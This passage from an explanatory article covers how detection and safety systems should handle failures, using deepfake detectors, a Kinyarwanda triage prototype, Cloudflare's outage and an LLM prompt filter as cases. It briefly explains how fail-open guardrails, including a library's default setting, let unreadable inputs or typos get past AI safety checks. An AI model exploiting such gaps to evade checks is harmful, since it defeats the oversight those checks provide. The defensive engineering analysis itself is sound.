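So on the site with one fake in 1,000, flagging every skipped file is right only if missing a fake is more than 999 times as bad as wrongly flagging a genuine file. (The formula leaves out declining, which has its own cost under Chow's rule.)

In a search for a missing person, flagging can easily be the better choice. As an invented example, suppose a drone takes 500 pictures that the detector can't process, and one in 5,000 such pictures shows the person. An operator who spends five seconds on each picture needs about 42 minutes to look at all 500, and has a 10% chance of finding the person. By the formula, this is worthwhile if finding the person is worth more than about seven hours of the operator's time, which it obviously is. A coin flip would send the operator only half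 the pictures, for a 5% chance, although the other half are just as worth looking at.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what people do with it. At Kenwood, the original alert took up about two minutes of safety officials' time. It did far more harm when the principal passed it on and armed officers went to the school. A system that only prompts somebody to look again can reasonably flag at a much lower base rate of real threats than one that sends the police.

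The relative harm of missed detections and false alarms can also change over time. When the Internal Waves Service started, it had few confirmed examples, and each missed wave was a lost training example, so it used a low threshold and accepted many false alarms. It now has thousands of examples but too little expert time. Pinelo and colleagues therefore prioritize precision, provided the classifier still catches at least 80% of the waves. The service can find missed waves later because the satellites photograph the same places again after 12 days and it rechecks the whole archive with each new model.

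The formula treats every false alarm as equally bad, which stops being true when there are too many to check. If the site flagged all 20,000 skipped files, its staff would have 20,864 flags and time to check only 1,000. Picking at random, they would find about 4 fakes a day, compared with 65 if the detector flagged only files it had analysed. Even a site that thinks a missed fake is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm would then do better to keep the skipped files separate from the files the detector analysed and flagged.

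## What should happen after a system declines

A common objection to null predictions is that they only pass the decision to someone else. If a detector returns "no answer" for a protest video, the site still has to publish the video or hold it back.

Declining does move the decision to the site, but that can be an improvement because the site has information that the detector lacks, such as how many people are about to see the video and whether the site could still undo a mistake tomorrow. However, this only works if the next step handles a missing answer sensibly. In the ensemble of image detectors that Singh and colleagues deployed, the next step was another program, which turned missing answers into near-certain ones.

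### How missing scores became "AI"

The ensemble's three detectors produce five scores because one of them, AIDE, comes in three separately trained versions. A *combiner* turns the five scores into one probability that the image is AI-generated. A failed detector originally returned 0.0 ("certainly real"). Singh and colleagues replaced that value with an explicit null, so the combiner then received a missing score when a detector failed.

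This looked safe because the combiner they used consists of 100 small decision trees, which accept missing scores. Each tree compares scores with cutoffs to choose between left and right branches, and ends at a number that raises or lowers the final probability. If a score is missing, the tree takes a default branch. When some training examples have missing scores, training chooses the default branches that work best for those examples, so a combiner can in principle learn what a missing score implies.

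But this combiner had never met a missing score in training, since the old code had written 0.0 instead. Its default branches were arbitrary, and nearly all of them led towards "AI". Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing all five scores with a substitute:

| Substitute for all five scores | Probability of "AI" |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0006 |
| Missing value | 0.9995 |
| The average of each score | 0.5990 |

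With no evidence, the combiner should return a value near 0.5. The missing values were as far from 0.5 as the zeros were, but in the opposite direction.

No user would have seen the 0.9995, because the system raises an error when all five scores are missing. When one to four are missing, it still gives a verdict. For a single-pixel image, four scores were missing and the fifth was 0.019, which indicates that the image is almost certainly real, but the combiner returned 0.9985. For an image of 4,096 by 3 pixels, the only two scores were 0.28 and 0.22, and the combiner returned 0.9991. The system attached a warning that some detectors had failed, but anyone who used only the number would have got the opposite of what the working detectors found.

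Singh and colleagues removed half of all scores at random and found that filling the gaps with average scores did the least damage. A combiner trained on complete data was right on 83.7% of images with averages in the gaps, 73.3% with missing values and 69.7% with zeros. Training the combiner on data with such gaps helped more, raising accuracy to between 90% and 91% with any of the three substitutes.

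### Detectors that fail together

Removing scores at random is too easy a test, because real failures tend to coincide. All three AIDE scores were missing on both troublesome images, because the three versions share a preprocessing step that selects small image patches. If each version fails on 1% of images, all three would fail together on one image in a million if their failures were independent, but on one in a hundred if a shared fault caused them.

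Singh and colleagues compare this with research from the 1980s on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. The versions fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

This is also why they no longer recommend retraining as the main remedy. A combiner can learn only from the failures in its training data, so a new kind of failure could again push its output in any direction. They prefer a fixed rule outside the combiner, under which the system gives a verdict only if at least two different detector designs have returned a score. The three versions of AIDE count as one design. Only one design returned a score for the single pixel, so the system would decline.

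The study's abstract says this rule prevents both errors, but the rule prevents only the one just described. Two designs returned scores for the 4,096 by 3 image, so the rule is satisfied and the combiner would still return 0.9991. Fixing this case requires a second rule, which bypasses the combiner and averages the remaining scores. The average is 0.25, which means "real".

Even that answer has weak support. In a test on screenshots, one of the two remaining detectors had labelled all 80 images "real", including the 30 that were AI-generated, so its vote adds very little. Declining on both images would probably be wiser, since three rows of pixels show almost nothing.

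Keeping the safety rule outside the main system is standard practice in some other fields. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how this works at ATLAS, one of the large experiments at CERN's particle collider. Routine control software runs the equipment, but a separate safety system with redundancy can override it and bring the equipment to a safe state.

The ensemble study covers one team's code, and only two of its 14 constructed inputs caused a partial failure. Singh and colleagues proposed their two rules after seeing these cases and did not test them on any others. None of the 2,080 ordinary test images caused a failure, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. It could be higher for ordinary uploads, because 2,000 of the test images were face photos of identical size and format. The study shows that a null can cause a confident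 error in a later step, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

### Failures that look like measurements

The ensemble suggests that developers need to give failures their own type and test every later step on it. Singh and colleagues list eleven faults in their system, and in nine of them the code had represented a failure as an ordinary value. They fixed that, but had not tested what the combiner would do with the new failure value.

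A similar error could have occurred in *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether an image generator has memorised what a named person looks like. The researchers generated four pictures for each name and measured how much the faces differed. Nearly identical faces suggest that the generator has memorised the person, and different faces suggest that it is making a face up. Before the faces are compared, face-finding software crops each picture, and it returns a completely black image when it finds no face. Four black images are identical, so a name that produced no recognisable faces would have looked perfectly memorised.

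A single black image would have distorted the result in the other direction. On the study's scale, four identical faces have a spread of 0. If one of the four images were black, and the software's description of it were unrelated to that of the face, the spread would be about 0.38. Invented names averaged 0.58 on one generator, so one black image would have moved the score of a perfectly memorised face about two thirds of the way towards that of an invented name.

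Alper and colleagues avoided this by excluding every name for which any picture had failed. In their comparison of real names with invented ones, a failure on either name removed the pair, which left only 996 of 1,269 pairs for one generator. The excluded names were also not a random sample. On two of the four generators, the software found no face in 5.6% to 6.6% of the pictures for invented names, compared with less than 1.8% for real names.

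Sometimes no part of the system detects the failure, so there is no null to pass on. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a prototype that sorts patients' written messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. Its language model needs a *tokenizer*, which converts text into units the model can process. When the tokenizer's files were missing, the model loaded without an error but received every word as the same "unknown" unit. It could no longer tell one word from another, yet the probabilities it produced still looked normal.

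Bayizere noticed the fault only because the results contradicted an older table. A test program now checks the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary and the share of unknown words. These checks would have caught the fault at once.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines such cases as those in which the system is failing but every measurement in place has a value typical of normal operation. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The share among all failures could be quite different, because unnoticed failures go unreported and failures that set off an alarm within minutes rarely end up in court documents.

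### Letting the input through or blocking it

Once the receiving system gets the null intact, the simplest policies are to block the input (fail closed) or let it through (fail open).

Failing closed makes most sense when wrongly admitting an input does permanent damage and wrongly blocking one does little harm. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter of this kind for messages that programmers write to AI coding assistants. A language model checks each message for passwords, personal data and confidential business information before the assistant receives it. If the check takes longer than ten seconds, returns an unreadable reply or hits a network error, the filter blocks the message. Blocking the message takes a little of the programmer's time but avoids the risk of leaking a password, which nobody could take back.

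The rule was less strict in the test than in the description. About 10% of the model's replies were not in the required format, and Park and colleagues used a more lenient parser to recover decisions from them instead of blocking the messages. With this parser, the filter stopped 96.5% of sensitive messages and wrongly blocked 3% of harmless ones. If it had blocked a message after every badly formatted reply, and those replies were spread evenly across messages, it would have wrongly blocked about 13% of harmless messages. Programmers would probably look for a way around a filter that blocked so many.

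A different model might avoid the problem. Two of the other three models tested always used the right format, but they caught fewer of the sensitive messages (90% and 86%).

Failing open makes most sense when blocking would affect many people at once and somebody can repair the damage later. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 after a configuration file grew too large for the software that estimates whether a visitor is a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). On the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic system, the bot check crashed and visitors got an error page. The main disruption lasted about three hours. For most websites, losing bot detection for that time would have done much less harm than losing visitors.

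Cloudflare's email protection, by contrast, kept delivering messages after losing one of its sources of information about senders. It detected spam less accurately, and Cloudflare later reviewed the affected messages. Cloudflare's login service failed closed, so people who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their applications, which was inconvenient but clearly better than admitting everybody.

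When the older version of the traffic system failed, it kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which was worse than either policy. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, because the failure again looked like a measurement.

The outage also shows that a policy for single files may not work when the check fails on every file. A site might accept the delay from blocking an occasional unreadable video, but a faulty update to the face-finder could make the site block every upload. A sensible safeguard would be to alert an engineer and switch to another policy when the share of skipped files exceeds a set limit.

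If a system fails open, anyone who can make an input unreadable can get it past the check. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* counts "fail-open" behaviour among the weaknesses in a new category of OWASP's list of web security risks.

Developers can also fail open without choosing to. OpenAI publishes Guardrails, a library of safety checks for programs that use its models. By default, if a check can't run, for instance because someone entered an invalid model name, the program continues and the library reports that the check was not triggered, the same result as when a check runs and finds nothing. A typo could therefore disable a check for months while its results look normal. OpenAI calls this setting "fail-safe" and the stricter one, which raises an error, "fail-secure".

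In medical triage neither policy is acceptable, because a clinic can't turn a patient away when its software fails and can't assume that the patient is well. An earlier version of Bayizere's prototype fell back on matching keywords when no model was available. It recognised only a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. (Bayizere gives no rates, because the script that produced them is lost.)

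Bayizere removed the keywords. If the model is missing or times out, the system now tells staff to assess the patient themselves and records no urgency. A case that the model declines, or answers with too little confidence, goes into the queue behind critical cases but ahead of urgent ones. Putting it last would treat a lack of information as a sign that the patient is fine.

Nobody has used this prototype with patients. Its queue order puts everyone in the urgent group behind the unclassified patients, some of whom will have minor complaints. If the model declines often, urgent patients could wait longer than they would without it.

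A video site has more options than a clinic. Since nearly all its uploads are genuine, it would normally let skipped files through. It could still leave them out of its recommendations, or hold a video for review once it starts to spread quickly. Most uploads never reach a large audience, so reviewing only the ones that spread would take far less work than checking everything in advance.

### The cost of human review

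Sending every skipped file to a person requires many reviewers. On the site with 100,000 uploads a day, the detector skips 20,000. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 667 hours a day. If a reviewer can manage six hours of careful viewing per shift, the site needs about 111 reviewers on duty every day.

The reviewers would be looking for about 20 fakes, and finding each one would take about 33 hours of viewing, even if they recognised all of them. A site with limited staff should first review the files that the detector has analysed and flagged, since about one in 13 of those is fake and finding one takes less than half an hour.

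Most skipped files don't need a person straight away, because the reason for skipping often indicates a next step that takes less work. The numbers below are invented.

| Reason for skipping | Files | Next step | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or crash | 6,000 | Retry once on other hardware | 1,000 |
| Unsupported format | 4,000 | Convert the file and try again | 400 |
| No usable face | 10,000 | Use a detector that judges the whole frame | 500 |
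| Total | 20,000 | | 1,900 |

Reviewing the remaining 1,900 files would take about 63 hours, or 11 reviewers. Some of those files won't open for a person either, and for those the site can ask the uploader for another copy.

### Retries and second tools

A retry helps with a temporary fault, such as a timeout on a busy server, but not when the same input fails in the same way every time. Singh and colleagues found a bug on Apple's chips that made AIDE fail on every image. Running it again on the same hardware would not have helped, but AIDE worked on the ordinary processor. Their software now tries a test image at start-up and switches processors if the result isn't a valid number.

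The switch slowed AIDE to about 4.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.05 seconds for the other two detectors together. At that speed, 20,000 images take about 24 hours on one machine, which is still far less than 667 hours of human work.

Retries can also prolong an outage. After Cloudflare had restored the configuration file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its customer dashboard for another 50 minutes. Programs should therefore limit their retries and wait longer between attempts.

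A second tool is useful only if it can process what the first one couldn't. Suppose a second detector normally skips 20% of files. If its failures were unrelated to those of the first, it would process 16,000 of the 20,000 skipped files. If both used the same face-finder and the first had skipped the files because it found no face, the second would process none. The site also has to measure the second tool's accuracy on the skipped files, because a tool that is accurate on ordinary portraits may not be accurate on protest videos.

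Running one model twice has the same limit. Bayizere proposes, but has not built, a check that would run the model again on a copy of the message without capitals and punctuation, and send the case to a person if the two answers differ. This would catch unstable answers, but a model without its tokenizer would give the same meaningless answer both times and pass the check. The check might also send staff a great many cases, because capitalising the text changed the predicted urgency for 31.5% of a sample of 200 messages, which came from only nine distinct sentences.

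### Sampling and the limits of reviewers

If the site can't review every skipped file, it can review a random sample. Checking 500 a day takes about 17 hours of work. If one skipped file in 1,000 is fake, most samples of that size will contain no fakes, so sampling is a poor way to find them. It is much better for detecting a change in the share of fakes. If forgers learned to make their files unreadable and that share rose to 5%, a sample of 500 would contain about 25 fakes.

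The site also needs a rule for files that its staff don't get to. Suppose they can review 15,000 of the 20,000 skipped files each day. The backlog grows by 5,000 a day, and after a month it contains 150,000 files, or ten days' work. Unless each file has a deadline and a default outcome, a site that holds files until review will block them for longer and longer. If a site publishes files before review, a fake may do its damage before anyone checks it.

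Even with enough staff, human review may not be accurate. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Bayizere measured how well people judge the cases that a system hands over, and related evidence is discouraging. In the best result with the highlighting tools that Rettinger and colleagues tested, people cleared 70% of genuine files. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly flag about 6,000 of the genuine skipped files every day.

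People and detectors can also make the same mistakes. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of AI-generated images that had fooled people, and almost all off-the-shelf detectors classified the images as real too.

The review of the gun alert at Kenwood High School went better at first. Safety officials looked at the image and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the principal missed the cancellation and called the police.

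What reviewers see first may also influence them. Bayizere had a Kinyarwanda speaker correct machine-drafted phrases and found that when the drafts were fluent, the speaker focused on their errors rather than on what a patient would say. The project had to rewrite the phrases from scratch, so Bayizere gave the Kiswahili writer no draft. This is one developer's experience with translation, not an experiment on deepfakes, but it is a reason to hide any fallback label or score from reviewers.

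A site can measure how accurate its reviewers are by mixing files with known answers into the queue. Alper and colleagues did something similar when they paid people to rate how alike two faces were. They hid a pair of real photos of the same person in each survey, and discarded two of the 38 surveys because the rater had scored that pair too low. For reviewers of skipped files, the planted examples should include the kinds that detectors skip, such as crowds filmed from above, because reviewers who do well on clear portraits may do much worse on those.
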